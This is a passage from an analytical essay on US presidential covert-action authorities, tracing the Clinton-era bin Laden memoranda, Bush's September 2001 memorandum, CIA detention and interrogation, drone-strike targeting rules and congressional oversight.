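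After December 1998, these fighters had explicit permission to kill, which makes that period the best test of whether the wording mattered. They did not attack bin Laden or his associates in 1999. As early as January, Clarke wrote that despite the expanded authority they "have shown no inclination to do so." The Commission concluded that the dispute over authority was "somewhat academic".

The evidence for the opposing view comes mostly from the Northern Alliance. When CIA officers told its commander, Ahmed Shah Massoud, that they wanted bin Laden captured and not killed, he told them they were crazy. Schroen thought the condition inhibited Massoud's men but did not stop them completely. A former head of the bin Laden unit recalled that his colleagues often said it would have been much easier to kill bin Laden.

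Officials had some reason to call the operations infeasible. In late 1999 the CIA gave both the tribal fighters and a planned Uzbek team less than a 10 percent chance of capturing bin Laden, and Massoud less than 15 percent. Capturing someone is usually harder than killing him, so some of what officials called infeasible was a result of their own instructions. But the tribal fighters had been allowed to kill, and the CIA still doubted that they would attack a heavily guarded man. Massoud's forces were far from Kandahar, and he would act only when it suited his own war against the Taliban.

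The agency thought American special operations troops would have a 95 percent chance of capturing bin Laden if Washington sent them, but that the chance of Washington sending them was less than 5 percent. Using proxies instead of Americans probably reduced the chance of capturing him more than the wording of any memorandum did.

### The case for broad authority

Many CIA officers, Pavitt among them, later blamed policymakers for denying them the authority they needed. Their complaint is the basis of an argument for broad findings. If Clinton had signed one document in 1998 that let the CIA capture or kill al Qaeda's leaders anywhere, with any partners it chose, the agency could have acted as soon as it found a target or recruited an ally. Its officers would have had the president's written permission, and lawyers would not have spent sixteen months rewriting the same few sentences.

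Radsan (2009), a former CIA lawyer, writes in *An Overt Turn on Covert Action* that a president who doesn't expect to do everything himself has to entrust some things to subordinates. Radsan adds that the agency is often blamed both for acting and for failing to act. After September 11, critics attacked it for trying to capture bin Laden instead of killing him. An officer who expects blame either way has good reason to want authority that covers whatever he ends up doing.

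Speed is the weakest part of the argument for broad findings in this case. The CIA asked for stronger language on December 21, 1998, Clinton signed on December 24, and the fighters in Afghanistan had their instructions by December 27. The Commission describes no operation that came too late because officials were waiting for a memorandum. After Clinton authorized work with foreign governments in July 1999, the Uzbek team still could not act before March 2000 because it needed basic equipment and training. But these memoranda concerned one man and his circle. A president who had to decide separately on hundreds of people in dozens of countries might well delay operations.

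Legal cover is a better argument for broad findings, since the fear of blame was real. But the agency had had a broad finding since 1986, and its managers still wanted a specific memorandum before the Tarnak Farms raid. An officer with only a general permission to fight terrorism can't know whether the president would stand behind him if a raid on a family compound went wrong.

The CIA's instructions in 1999 were unclear, which is easy to confuse with being narrow. A memorandum saying that the Northern Alliance could kill bin Laden on sight would have been clear but narrow, because it would have named one target and one partner. A broad finding that authorized "all appropriate measures" could have produced the same quarrel over whether killing was appropriate.

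The argument about drafting has more support, because Clinton's memoranda changed direction twice within a few months and the people who had to carry them out lost track of what he wanted. One stable text would have been easier to follow. Yet most of the drafting concerned whether the United States should have a particular man killed, and by whom. A president ought to decide that personally, even if it takes several drafts. Under a broad finding, the same dispute would probably have taken place inside the CIA, where senior officers also disagreed.

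In March 2001 Condoleezza Rice, George W. Bush's national security adviser, asked Tenet to combine the existing authorities in one document and add wider ones. Tenet delivered drafts that month, but told her deputy, Stephen Hadley, that a government should ordinarily settle its policy before writing the authorities to carry it out. Hadley agreed and set the drafts aside during a policy review that lasted through the summer. Tenet's point is a good objection to broad findings in general, because officials who receive the authority first may end up making the policy as they use it.

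On September 10, 2001, Hadley asked Tenet for new drafts covering a larger, much better-funded program in Afghanistan, with a separate section on disrupting al Qaeda's command. A week later, after the attacks, Bush signed a memorandum far broader than any of Clinton's.

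## The memorandum of September 17, 2001, and CIA detention

On September 17, 2001, President George W. Bush signed a Memorandum of Notification (MON) that allowed the CIA to capture people and hold them in secret. It described a type of person and let the CIA decide who fit, whereas Clinton's memoranda had been about Osama bin Laden and the men around him. The CIA went on to detain at least 119 people, at least 26 of whom did not fit the description, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Committee Study of the Central Intelligence Agency's Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014). The committee's staff based the study on more than six million pages of records, most of them the CIA's own.

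### Six days of drafting

Work on the memorandum began on the morning of the attacks. In his memoir *Company Man*, Rizzo (2014), a CIA lawyer who soon became the agency's acting general counsel, recalls ignoring the order to evacuate headquarters and listing possible covert actions from memory on a legal pad. He thought Clinton's memoranda were full of conditions, and that even the bolder draft CIA director George Tenet had given the new administration early in 2001 no longer went far enough.

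One of his notes read "capture, detain and question". He reasoned that a dead man couldn't tell anyone what his colleagues were planning. He had no idea where the CIA would hold prisoners, since it had never held any in his 25 years there, and he writes that how it would question them "did not cross my mind".

Over the next few days John Bellinger, the legal adviser to the National Security Council (NSC), brought together senior lawyers from the White House and the national security agencies to settle the terms. Bush signed the memorandum six days after the attacks. The intelligence committees received it a day later, and Rizzo remembers members of both parties asking whether it gave the CIA enough authority.

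Detention on this scale was new. On September 14, three days before Bush signed the memorandum, a CIA official asked the agency's stations abroad to suggest places for prisons. Tenet had advised in the spring that policy should come before authorities. The government instead authorized detention before anyone had decided where the CIA would keep its prisoners, under what rules, or what would eventually happen to them.

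### The text

Most of the memorandum is still secret. The best evidence for its wording is a passage that the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence quotes. It authorizes the CIA director to "undertake operations designed to capture and detain" people who pose a "continuing, serious threat of violence or death" to Americans or American interests, or who are "planning terrorist activities". The committee, which had a copy, says the memorandum made no reference to interrogation.

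Much of the rest comes from Rizzo, who had helped to write the memorandum and had reasons to defend it. He says it was several pages long, with one short paragraph on capture and detention and another on lethal action. In 2014 he believed it was still in force, although he had left the agency by then. His notes from September 11 included the word "question", which was evidently left out of the final text.

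The memorandum required that a detainee pose a continuing and serious threat, which would not obviously cover someone who had once lent money to a terrorist or who knew where one lived. On this point it was narrower than a finding that allows action against anyone officials consider dangerous. Its weakness was that nobody outside the CIA had to agree that a prisoner met the standard. The agency's earlier powers had covered named individuals awaiting criminal charges, so a prosecutor would soon have looked at each case. The new memorandum gave the CIA wide discretion over whom it held, on what evidence and for how long.

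The government fought for years to keep even this much secret. The American Civil Liberties Union and other groups sued for the document in 2004 under the Freedom of Information Act, and the CIA at first refused to say whether it existed. In November 2006, two months after Bush publicly acknowledged the secret prisons, the agency admitted that the document existed but released none of the text. A trial judge ordered the government to disclose references in Justice Department memoranda to the source of the CIA's authority, but a federal appeals court in New York reversed that order in 2012.

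The Senate committee made the detention standard public in December 2014. Similar fragments have since appeared in other lawsuits. Rizzo's chapter on the memorandum became a court exhibit in August 2015, and the first page of the Senate study's chapter *Overall History and Operation of the CIA's Detention and Interrogation Program* became one in November 2016. By then the CIA had held no prisoners for more than eight years. While it held them, outsiders could not have argued that a particular prisoner didn't meet the standard, because they didn't know what it was.

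### How the power to detain moved down

Bush gave the power to Tenet. On October 8, 2001, Tenet delegated its management to James Pavitt, who now ran the CIA's operations directorate, and Cofer Black, the head of its Counterterrorist Center. Tenet's condition was that his officers put every request and approval for a capture or detention in writing.

On December 17, 2001, Pavitt cancelled the paperwork requirement and sent a cable giving "blanket approval" to CIA officers in one region, whose name is redacted in the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's account. Those officers could now decide for themselves who met the memorandum's standard. Tenet's rule had lasted ten weeks in that region and ended more than three months before the CIA took its first prisoner.

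By March 2002 headquarters had told officers that they could also detain people who were not important targets but might have information about people who were. The Senate committee considers this an expansion beyond the language of the memorandum, and it is hard to read it any other way, since a driver might know where his employer sleeps without planning an attack himself. Section 3093 requires the president's authorization to widen the scope of a covert action, but the Senate account of the March instruction mentions only CIA headquarters.

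A lawyer at the Counterterrorist Center restated the original limit in a cable on April 7, 2003. Officers could detain a specific person only if they had an "articulable basis" for concluding that he was a continuing, serious threat or was planning an attack. Suspecting that he knew something valuable was not enough, and belonging to a particular group or family was not necessarily enough.

The same cable partly supports the looser rules. It noted that "at this stage in the war" officers had time to document most operations in advance, which implies that they might not have had time earlier. That is plausible for officers working close to the fighting in late 2001. It would explain letting them act before doing the paperwork, but not letting them skip it altogether. The CIA could have given its officers something like the president's 48-hour rule for emergencies.

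The correction came late and did not fully work. The CIA had already detained 40 of the 119 people by the end of January 2003. In January 2004, nine months after the cable, it seized Khalid al-Masri, a German citizen, because officers in its bin Laden unit believed he had "key information" that could help them catch others. The CIA did not claim in the cable ordering his transfer that he was himself a threat. CIA officers in the country where he was held soon doubted that he had links to terrorists, but the bin Laden unit resisted releasing him. The CIA's inspector general later found his prolonged detention unjustified. The agency's director took no action against the officer involved, on the ground that "mistakes should be expected in a business filled with uncertainty".

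### The people in custody

The count of 26 wrongful detentions, 22 percent of the total, is probably too low. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence included only prisoners whom the CIA had judged not to meet the standard for detention. It left out cases where CIA officers disagreed about whether a prisoner met it, and many others where the agency learned only after interrogating a man that he was no threat.

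Some of the 26 were cases of mistaken identity. The CIA subjected one man to ice-water baths and kept him awake and standing for 66 hours before concluding that he was probably not the person it had wanted. It held two others because another prisoner had invented information about them under coercion. A narrower memorandum might not have prevented these mistakes, since officers can seize the wrong person even when the president has specified whom to detain.

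Other cases resulted more from the CIA's loose reading of its authority. It held a man whom the study describes as "intellectually challenged" only to put pressure on a relative, and used a recording of him crying to do so. It detained another man as "useful leverage" against a family member. Neither man could have met either of the memorandum's tests, and an official required to write down a reason for holding them under it would have had trouble doing so.

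The CIA did sometimes enforce the standard. Headquarters recognized that at least four prisoners did not meet it, but had officers move them to prisons run by the host country instead of releasing them. That country held them only because the CIA asked. The agency seems to have treated the memorandum as a limit on whom it could hold itself, but not on whom it could ask others to hold. The cables that arranged these transfers gave no legal basis for them.

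The CIA never compiled a complete and accurate list of its prisoners. In December 2003 one of its stations reported the "unsettling discovery" that it was holding a number of people it knew very little about. The agency told Congress and the public that it had held fewer than a hundred people. In January 2009 an officer briefed director Michael Hayden on a higher count. According to an email the officer sent himself, Hayden told him to keep the number at 98 and to choose whatever starting date would produce that figure.

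### How interrogation came under the memorandum

Ordinary questioning follows naturally from a power to detain, since anyone would expect the CIA to ask a captured man about an attack he had been planning. It is harder to decide whether the memorandum also covered coercion.

CIA practice at the time suggests that the memorandum did not authorize coercive interrogation. A handbook that the agency updated in October 2001 ruled out torture, cruel or degrading treatment, and any interrogation that used force. The CIA had told the Senate committee in 1989 that inhumane techniques were counterproductive because they tended to produce false answers. In early November 2001, seven weeks after Bush signed the memorandum, headquarters said that interrogators could use methods that generally matched what American courts accepted as lawful. Because the memorandum covered detention and did not mention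 interrogation, Bush would have had no reason to think he was changing these rules.

The CIA planned its prisons on similar assumptions. In September 2001 headquarters told its stations that any detention site would have to meet American standards for prisoners of war, and in November it specified the standards of American prisons. It concluded that the best site would be a U.S. military base abroad. Rizzo recalls that Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld did not want to be the CIA's jailer, and that the Counterterrorist Center preferred sole control of important prisoners anyway.

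The first prisoner was Abu Zubaydah, captured in late March 2002, whom the CIA wrongly took for a senior member of al Qaeda. If the government had held him on a military base, it would have had to declare him to the Red Cross. The CIA instead proposed a secret site in another country, and Bush personally approved it at his intelligence briefing on March 29. The NSC's principals, the senior cabinet members who normally advise the president on such decisions, had not discussed the plan. The White House later chose not to learn the locations of further sites, in case someone accidentally revealed them.

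FBI agents questioned Abu Zubaydah first, and he gave them useful information from his hospital bed. The CIA then took over and kept him in isolation for 47 days without asking him anything. In July 2002, a psychologist under contract to the agency proposed 12 coercive methods. The methods came from a military course that prepares American personnel for capture by enemies who ignore the Geneva Conventions. The CIA called the ones it adopted "enhanced interrogation techniques". They included slamming a prisoner against a wall, keeping him awake for days, shutting him in a small box, and waterboarding, in which interrogators pour water over a cloth on the prisoner's face so that he feels he is drowning. The agency used such techniques on at least 39 people.

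CIA documents soon treated all this as part of what Bush had authorized in September 2001. For example, the title of the guidelines that Tenet signed in January 2003 refers to interrogations "conducted pursuant to" the memorandum, but the opening of the CIA text says only that the prisoners' detention rests on it. According to an undated CIA paper, Tenet ordered a program in mid-2002 to "capture, detain, and interrogate" under the memorandum. The paper also cites Reagan's 1986 finding on terrorism, issued at least 16 years before the paper was written.

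*Approved Interogation Program*, an undated briefing paper for the White House and the NSC, also presents the authority to capture and detain as covering interrogation. After describing Bush's grant of that authority, it says that the CIA set up its interrogation program "under this covert action authority". The paper also describes the people the CIA could detain as terrorists "and their supporters", words that don't appear in the passage of the memorandum that the Senate committee quotes. Anyone in the White House who relied on the paper would have thought the memorandum was broader than the quoted text supports.

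The January 2003 guidelines also show how far the CIA had moved from its first plans. They required a detention site to meet only basic health needs. At the site that the Senate study calls COBALT, guards kept prisoners shackled in total darkness with a bucket for a toilet. One prisoner, Gul Rahman, had died there in November 2002, probably of hypothermia. A few months later, the CIA's inspectors found that COBALT, which by then had space heaters and weekly medical checks, met the new standard.

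### Who reviewed the interrogations

Several people outside the CIA did examine the interrogations separately. On July 13, 2002, CIA lawyers described the 12 proposed methods to lawyers from the NSC and the Justice Department. National security adviser Condoleezza Rice then asked the CIA to wait for a formal legal opinion. She also wanted evidence on whether waterboarding and a staged burial would cause lasting mental harm.

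Attorney General John Ashcroft approved ten methods orally on July 24 and waterboarding two days later. The staged burial was dropped. Rice said on July 31 that she would not object if Ashcroft found the techniques lawful, and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel finished its written opinion the next day. The CIA began using the techniques on August 4. In 2003 the agency asked the White House to confirm its support for the program because officials had publicly said that the United States treated prisoners humanely. Senior policymakers reauthorized the program after a briefing that July.

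These were new decisions by people who would not carry out the interrogations, so they count as separate review. The decisions about whom to detain received less review. In February 2002 a CIA lawyer told Senate staff that their conversation was "the only peer review" the agency's lawyers had received of their powers under the memorandum.

But the reviewers depended heavily on what the CIA told them. Headquarters told the Justice Department that the interrogation team believed Abu Zubaydah was withholding critical information about threats, but the team had described its aim as becoming confident that he was not holding anything back. The Justice Department did not independently check the CIA's claims. It warned that its conclusions might not hold if the facts changed, but the CIA rarely reported changes. Six days into the coercive phase, the interrogators thought Abu Zubaydah probably did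 not know of any current threat, and headquarters told them to continue.

The August 2002 opinion was also worded to cover only one man, Abu Zubaydah, but the CIA went on to apply it to others, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence. The memorandum about detention had similarly become an authority for interrogation. Interrogators used the techniques on at least 17 prisoners without approval from CIA headquarters. They also doused prisoners with cold water and slapped them on the abdomen, which the Justice Department had not approved at the time.

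The Justice Department's lawyers considered whether the techniques would violate the law against torture, and Rice considered whether the possible intelligence was worth it. The published record of these meetings doesn't show anyone asking whether the president's memorandum covered coercive interrogation. This question would have mattered even if the Justice Department had been right about the torture statute, because a covert action also needs a presidential finding.

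On August 31, 2006, after the Supreme Court had ruled on the treatment of prisoners in *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld*, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2006) sent Rizzo its opinion on whether living conditions in the prisons complied with the Geneva Conventions. It described the program as one for people who "pose serious threats to the United States" or were planning attacks. The opinion omitted the word "continuing", though the lawyers may have been abbreviating.

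What Bush knew remains unclear. In July 2002 the CIA prepared notes for briefing him on the techniques, and the White House counsel had the reference to waterboarding removed. On August 2 the NSC's legal adviser told the CIA that there would be no briefing, but that Tenet had policy approval to proceed. Tenet told the CIA's inspector general a year later that he had never discussed the interrogation program with the president. According to CIA records, Bush was first briefed on the specific techniques in April 2006, after interrogators had used them on 38 of the 39 prisoners who would ever undergo them. The records also describe his discomfort with the image of a man in a diaper chained to a ceiling.

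Bush, however, writes in his autobiography that he discussed the techniques with Tenet in 2002 and approved them himself. Rizzo's memoir disputes this. Bush could have had a private conversation that left no trace in the CIA's files, and a former president has little to gain by claiming responsibility for waterboarding. But Tenet made his statement in 2003, much closer to the events, and he had little apparent reason to conceal the president's approval from an inspector investigating his agency. The CIA's version therefore seems more likely. If it is right, the president, the only person who could legally authorize a covert action, had not considered the most controversial part of this one until it was nearly over.

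### What Congress learned

Both intelligence committees knew about the power to detain almost from the start. In November 2001 Pavitt promised the Senate committee that it would hear about every person the CIA took into custody. He said the agency would not engage in torture, but wondered aloud what he should do with a prisoner who had hidden a nuclear weapon set to explode the next day. The same month, a CIA lawyer told the committee's staff that the prospect of holding people forever was "terrifying".

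The committees learned much less about how the CIA used this power. On April 18, 2002, the agency told the Senate committee that it had no current plans to develop a detention facility, although it was already holding Abu Zubaydah in one. The committee learned of his capture on April 24, but not his location.

The leaders of the House committee first heard about the coercive techniques in early September 2002, and the chairman and vice chairman of the Senate committee first heard about them on September 27. By then the CIA had finished using them on Abu Zubaydah. The House leaders had asked whether the techniques were legal, but a CIA lawyer deleted the sentence recording this question from the draft record of the meeting. His superior Jose Rodriguez, who ran the Counterterrorist Center, replied "short and sweet". The only record of the Senate briefing is a one-paragraph note saying that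 it took place.

Bob Graham, the chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, wanted his staff to visit the interrogation sites and talk to the interrogators. The CIA refused, and noted internally that he would be leaving the committee in January 2003. The agency told the other senators on the committee nothing about the interrogations until September 6, 2006, a few hours before Bush announced the program publicly. By then, 117 of the 119 known prisoners had entered CIA custody.

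Waterboarding prisoners in secret prisons abroad seems easily to qualify as a "significant undertaking" that required written notice to Congress, because a leak could damage relations with the host countries. The CIA's briefings for a few leaders may have technically complied with the law, depending on how formally the White House had limited access. But those leaders heard about the techniques only after the CIA had first used them, when it was too late to advise against doing so.

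Wider knowledge of the program did make a difference. Several senators wrote to the CIA to object after learning what it was doing. In February 2008 Congress voted to restrict the agency to the interrogation methods in the Army's field manual, but Bush vetoed the bill in March. President Obama imposed the same restriction by executive order in January 2009 and barred the CIA from holding prisoners for more than short, transitory periods. These measures ended the program but, if Rizzo is right, left the memorandum in force.

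### The CIA's response and the minority's objections

The CIA responded to the study in June 2013, before the committee published it, and the final version quotes many of the replies. The agency accepted that it had wrongly detained some people. It said the number was "far fewer" than 26 but gave no figure or list of its own, so it is hard to give that claim much weight. It also conceded that it had often been too slow to release prisoners. Of the 26 cases, it resolved only three in less than 31 days, and most took three to six months.

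The CIA argued that the difference between 119 prisoners and "fewer than 100" was not "substantively meaningful", because the program had held about a hundred people, "not 10 and not 200". This is a fair point about the program's size. But the larger problem was that the agency could not say exactly whom it had held, and a detention standard is of little use if nobody tracks the people it applies to.

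The CIA also said that the White House had dictated the limits on briefing Congress, although it admitted it was comfortable with them. This account shifts some of the blame for the secrecy from the agency to the president's staff. It fits other evidence in the study, such as the White House's decision not to brief Secretary of State Colin Powell on the details until September 2003. According to an earlier internal CIA email, the White House was "extremely concerned" that he would "blow his stack".

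Six of the committee's 15 members voted against the study in December 2012. The Republican minority, led by Saxby Chambliss, argued that the program had produced valuable intelligence, which the majority denied. They also complained that the staff had interviewed none of the officials involved. The majority said a Justice Department criminal investigation had made interviews impractical, because the CIA would not compel employees to talk while they faced possible prosecution. The staff instead used records of earlier interviews by the CIA's inspector general and oral history program.

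The complaint about interviews has some merit. The criminal investigation ended on August 30, 2012, more than three months before the committee voted, and the committee could have delayed its report to question people. Interviews might have helped settle what Tenet told Bush in 2002, and so might some 9,400 CIA documents that the White House withheld while it considered claiming executive privilege. The complaint matters less for the history of the detention power, which rests on dated memoranda and cables. For example, the cable shows that Pavitt dropped the requirement for written approvals, although he could have explained why in an interview.

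## Killing under the 2001 memorandum and a program Congress was not told about

The memorandum of September 17, 2001, also gave the CIA permission to kill. The agency used it mainly for drone strikes, which the intelligence committees knew about. For almost eight years it also worked intermittently on a plan to send small teams to kill or capture al Qaeda leaders, but it did not tell the committees about that plan until June 2009.

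### Who would give the order

In the months before September 11, George Tenet doubted that the CIA should fire missiles at anyone. The Air Force was arming the Predator, a remotely piloted aircraft that could circle over a target and hit it within seconds of an order, whereas a cruise missile took hours to arrive. Chesney (2012), in *Military-Intelligence Convergence and the Law of the Title 10/Title 50 Debate*, describes Tenet asking who would take the shot and whether the country's leaders were comfortable with the CIA acting outside the military chain of command. Two senior CIA officials said either of them would happily pull the trigger. Tenet was appalled and told them that neither they nor he had the authority to do it.

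In August 2001 the deputies to the government's top national security officials concluded that the CIA could lawfully kill bin Laden or one of his lieutenants with a Predator. Four days after the attacks, Tenet asked Bush for authority to kill and detain al Qaeda members anywhere in the world. According to the journalist Bob Woodward, on whom Chesney relies here, Tenet wanted approval for a whole program so the CIA would not have to return to the president for each operation. Bush agreed, and the order he signed two days later modified Reagan's 1986 finding on terrorism and replaced Clinton's memoranda.

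The memorandum was therefore deliberately broad. Tenet had asked in the spring who would make these decisions, and after September 17 he usually made them himself.

### What ties the strikes to the memorandum

No published document says that a particular drone strike was carried out under the memorandum, but the indirect evidence is good. John Rizzo, who helped draft the memorandum, remembers a paragraph on lethal action. Chesney concludes from memoirs and press reports that the CIA carried out its strikes under it. Radsan cites a *New York Times* article, published within days of the first strike, whose headline said that the strike followed rules set out by Bush.

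It is less clear whom the memorandum allowed the CIA to kill. Chesney quotes two newspaper paraphrases. The *New York Times* wrote that the agency could kill or capture "Qaeda militants around the globe", while the *Washington Post* mentioned bin Laden and "other senior members of al-Qaeda and other terrorist groups". Only the first description covers an ordinary fighter. The difference mattered little while the CIA was hunting a few well-known men, but it mattered much more from 2008, when the agency increasingly killed people it could not name.

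### From one car in Yemen to a campaign in Pakistan

In November 2002 a Predator drone followed a car through a remote part of Yemen and sent live video to CIA headquarters. Tenet approved a strike, which killed all six men in the car. The target was Qaed Salim Sinan al-Harethi, whom American officials suspected of organizing the bombing of the USS *Cole* two years earlier. One of his companions, Kamal Derwish, was an American citizen.

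Unnamed officials soon broke the secrecy by telling reporters that Yemen's government had approved the strike and that the dead men were combatants under international law.

In 2009, Radsan asked whether a president could designate fifty members of al Qaeda and leave the CIA to go after "similarly situated persons". He also asked whether the director could order a Predator strike under the broadest presidential authorization or had to go back for approval. Section 3093 does not clearly require the director to go back.

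Almost two years passed before the next known CIA drone strike, which killed a Pakistani militant named Nek Muhammad in the summer of 2004. New America, a think tank, has tracked the strikes in Pakistan since then. Chesney gives these figures, mostly from its database:

| Year | CIA drone strikes in Pakistan |
|---|---|
| 2004 | 1 |
| 2005 | 2 |
| 2006 | At least 2 |
| 2007 | 4 |
| 2008 | 4 in the first half, then dozens |
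| 2009 | 53 |
| 2010 | 118 |
| 2011, to late August | 56 |

(Chesney's main text gives 188 for 2010, but that looks like a misprint, since his footnote gives 118 and he says the rate "more than doubled".) New America's later counts show a long decline, to three strikes in 2016.

The campaign changed the CIA. By 2011, about a fifth of its analysts were "targeters", who identified or located people for possible attack.

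### The widening in 2008

Until 2008 the United States asked Pakistan's permission before each strike. American officials came to believe that the Pakistanis sometimes delayed a strike to warn the targets. A former official recalled that when asked, the Pakistanis usually refused, promised to think about it, or said the target had disappeared.

In the summer of 2008 Bush said that he'd "had enough". He ordered more strikes on al Qaeda leaders and on specific camps, and from then on Pakistan heard about a strike only as it happened or a few minutes later.

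The CIA also began to choose its targets differently. Its director, Michael Hayden, and the director of national intelligence, Mike McConnell, had pressed Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, for more freedom to operate. Musharraf agreed to let drones attack targets other than leaders the CIA had identified. These attacks became known as signature strikes, in which officers infer from a pattern of behavior that people are militants, without knowing who they are. The pattern might be armed men training at a known camp, or a convoy heading for the Afghan border.

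Signature strikes, which target people by a pattern of behavior rather than by name, risked mistakes in the tribal areas of Pakistan, where many men who belonged to no militant group carried weapons and traveled in groups. Such mistakes are also much harder to prove, even after the strike, because there is no file on a named target that an officer can consult beforehand and others can check later. Supporters point out that soldiers in a war don't need to know an enemy's name before shooting at him. They can also argue that killing only leaders leaves the rest of the organization free to plan attacks.

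Whether the memorandum covered signature strikes depends on which newspaper paraphrase is closer to its text. If it covered militants generally, the CIA needed no further authorization from the president. If it covered only senior figures, the change widened the covert action, and section 3093 required the president to authorize it and notify Congress. Bush ordered the 2008 campaign himself, so it has a stronger claim to presidential authorization than the detentions, where CIA headquarters seems to have widened the criteria on its own. But the public record doesn't show whether he put the change in a new memorandum.

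### Who approved the killing

The president made the major decisions about the campaign. In October 2009, for example, Barack Obama gave the CIA more drones and let it operate in parts of Pakistan's tribal areas that had been off limits or discouraged.

The CIA director routinely decided on individual strikes. Chesney compares him to a military commander who weighs the value of a target against the risk to bystanders. Rizzo told *Newsweek* in 2011 that agency lawyers prepared a short file on each proposed target for his approval, and that about 30 people were on the list at any one time. This review was a real check, but it was run by the same agency that would do the killing, and it is hard to see how it could have worked for people whose names nobody knew.

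Obama kept some decisions for himself, including the order for the May 2011 raid in Pakistan that killed bin Laden. Navy commandos carried out the raid, but the CIA director, Leon Panetta, was formally in command because the government treated it as an intelligence operation. Before a drone killed Anwar al-Awlaki, an American member of al Qaeda, in Yemen that September, the Justice Department wrote a legal opinion on whether the government could kill him.

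The military had stricter rules for the same kind of work. Around 2003 or 2004, it received a standing order for secret operations against al Qaeda in at least 15 countries, with approval requirements that varied by country. According to reporting that Chesney cites, its special operations troops could kill al Qaeda targets in Afghanistan and Iraq without higher approval, but they needed approval from the secretary of defense in Somalia and from the president in Pakistan or Syria. The CIA director could order the killing of the same target in Pakistan on his own authority.

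That order is also the best counterexample to the argument that speed requires broad authority. Before it, the military sought approval case by case, which could take days when the opportunity lasted hours. The standing order solved much of this problem by settling in advance who could approve what, while leaving decisions about the riskiest countries to the president.

A broad finding can also draw in operations from agencies with stricter rules. Press reports in 2010 and 2011 suggested that the military needed the Yemeni government's consent to act in Yemen and the CIA did not, so military units sometimes had a reason to work under the CIA's authority. The CIA and military drones used in the operation against al-Awlaki all flew under the CIA's authority.

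### What the committees saw

The committees learned far more about drone strikes than they had about interrogations. Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the Senate committee, wrote in a letter published in May 2012 that the committee received the key details shortly after every strike, and that its staff had held 28 monthly meetings to review the records and question the program's legality and precision. That would put the first meeting around the beginning of 2010, more than five years after the strikes in Pakistan began.

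Regular review like this is valuable because CIA officers have a reason to be careful when they know outsiders will examine a strike. But the committee did not approve targets, and it reviewed each strike only after people had been killed. It also depended on the CIA for most of what it knew about who the dead were.

Oversight of the agency's other lethal work seems to have been weaker. Woodward reported in 2010 that the CIA had built an army of 3,000 men in Afghanistan, mostly Afghans, who also crossed into Pakistan. Chesney treats killing through proxy forces as another power that the CIA exercised under the 2001 memorandum. American officials said that the agency's operations outside the drone campaign killed few people, while human rights groups thought they killed more than the drones did. Intelligence and congressional officials admitted that they had never seen a CIA casualty count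 that included these other operations, so it is unclear what the claim of few deaths was based on.

### Rules that presidents added and removed

In May 2013 Obama signed the *Presidential Policy Guidance*, a set of rules for killing and capturing terrorism suspects outside active war zones. To be killed, a target had to pose a continuing, imminent threat to Americans, and capture had to be infeasible. Officials also needed "near certainty" that the target was present and that no civilians would be hurt. Other agencies reviewed each proposed target, and the decision went to Obama if they disagreed or if the target was American. The government kept the text secret until 2016, when it released a redacted copy after a lawsuit.

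These rules came close to giving targeting a separate review, but they had a large exception. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2015 that Obama had secretly exempted the CIA's strikes in Pakistan from the imminent-threat requirement. That January, a strike near the Afghan border had killed two hostages, the American Warren Weinstein and the Italian Giovanni Lo Porto. The CIA had been watching the compound but didn't know the hostages were inside.

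President Trump replaced Obama's rules in 2017 with his *Principles, Standards, and Procedures*. A target no longer had to pose an imminent threat, and officials could approve strikes under a general plan for each country without sending every case to the White House. The new rules still required "near certainty" that civilians would not be harmed, but allowed exceptions. In 2019 Trump revoked Obama's requirement that the government publish a yearly estimate of the people killed in strikes outside war zones, including strikes by the CIA.

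President Biden suspended Trump's rules on taking office in January 2021. In July 2022 he approved the CIA drone strike in Kabul that killed Ayman al-Zawahiri, bin Laden's successor, and announced the death on television. That October he signed a *Presidential Policy Memorandum* under which officials normally needed the president's approval before targeting a person. The memorandum also restored the near-certainty standard. In February 2025, news organizations reported that the second Trump administration had loosened the limits again and given military commanders more freedom to choose targets. The reports did not make clear what changed for the CIA.

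The rules show that a president can limit a broad finding without amending it. Obama and Biden added restrictions on who could be a target and who had to approve the strike, two points the memorandum had apparently left fairly open. But each president could undo his predecessor's rules with a signature, and the public usually learned the details only years later. If the memorandum itself had required the president to approve each name, Trump would have had to change the covert action to drop the requirement, and he would probably have had to tell the committees in writing under section 3093.

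### The plan for teams

Soon after September 11, the CIA began to consider sending small teams to find al Qaeda leaders and capture or kill them at close range. Unlike drones, such teams could take prisoners. Officials later told reporters that the teams were meant to avoid the civilian casualties of air strikes.

According to the press accounts that Chesney assembles, the CIA dropped the program in 2004 as ineffective, revived it briefly in 2005 and then left it inactive until 2009. The *New York Times* reported that the agency hired contractors from the security company Blackwater in 2004 to help, and that it spent several million dollars without capturing or killing anyone.

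In 2009 CIA officers proposed to start training possible team members, which would have involved "crossing international boundaries". Panetta had been director for four months when he learned of the program on June 23. He canceled it that day, and on June 24 he called emergency meetings with both intelligence committees.

Democrats on the House committee soon accused the CIA of misleading Congress. CBS News' *Secret CIA Al Qaeda Plan Leaked In Report* relays an official's account of the briefing, in which Panetta said he had seen no sign that the effort itself was illegal or inappropriate. He also said that, according to notes he had been given, Vice President Dick Cheney had directed the CIA not to tell Congress about it.

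Chesney finds the uproar puzzling, since the CIA was killing people in Pakistan every week or so and Congress knew it. He suspects that people become more uncomfortable as the CIA's methods look less military. That is probably part of the explanation, but the methods also differ in practice, because gunmen in a foreign city can be arrested, tried and identified as Americans, perhaps in a country friendly to the United States. The committees would reasonably want to discuss that risk beforehand.

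### Whether the law required notice

The CIA's defenders said the agency had nothing to report. A former intelligence official told reporters that the effort was "sporadic" and "embryonic", that it had never produced the intelligence needed for a killing, and that the agency did not consider it a covert action. Every director since 2001 had agreed not to brief Congress. The defenders could add that Congress already knew Bush had authorized the killing of al Qaeda leaders, so the teams were only another way to do that.

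Feinstein replied that "the law is very clear" and that the failure to notify was a big problem. Silvestre Reyes, who chaired the House committee, also thought keeping the program secret would have violated the National Security Act, according to JURIST's *Cheney ordered CIA to withhold secret program from Congress* (2009). Senator John Cornyn, a Republican, agreed that the CIA should keep Congress informed, but he suspected Democrats were trying to protect House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, who had recently accused the agency of lying to her about waterboarding.

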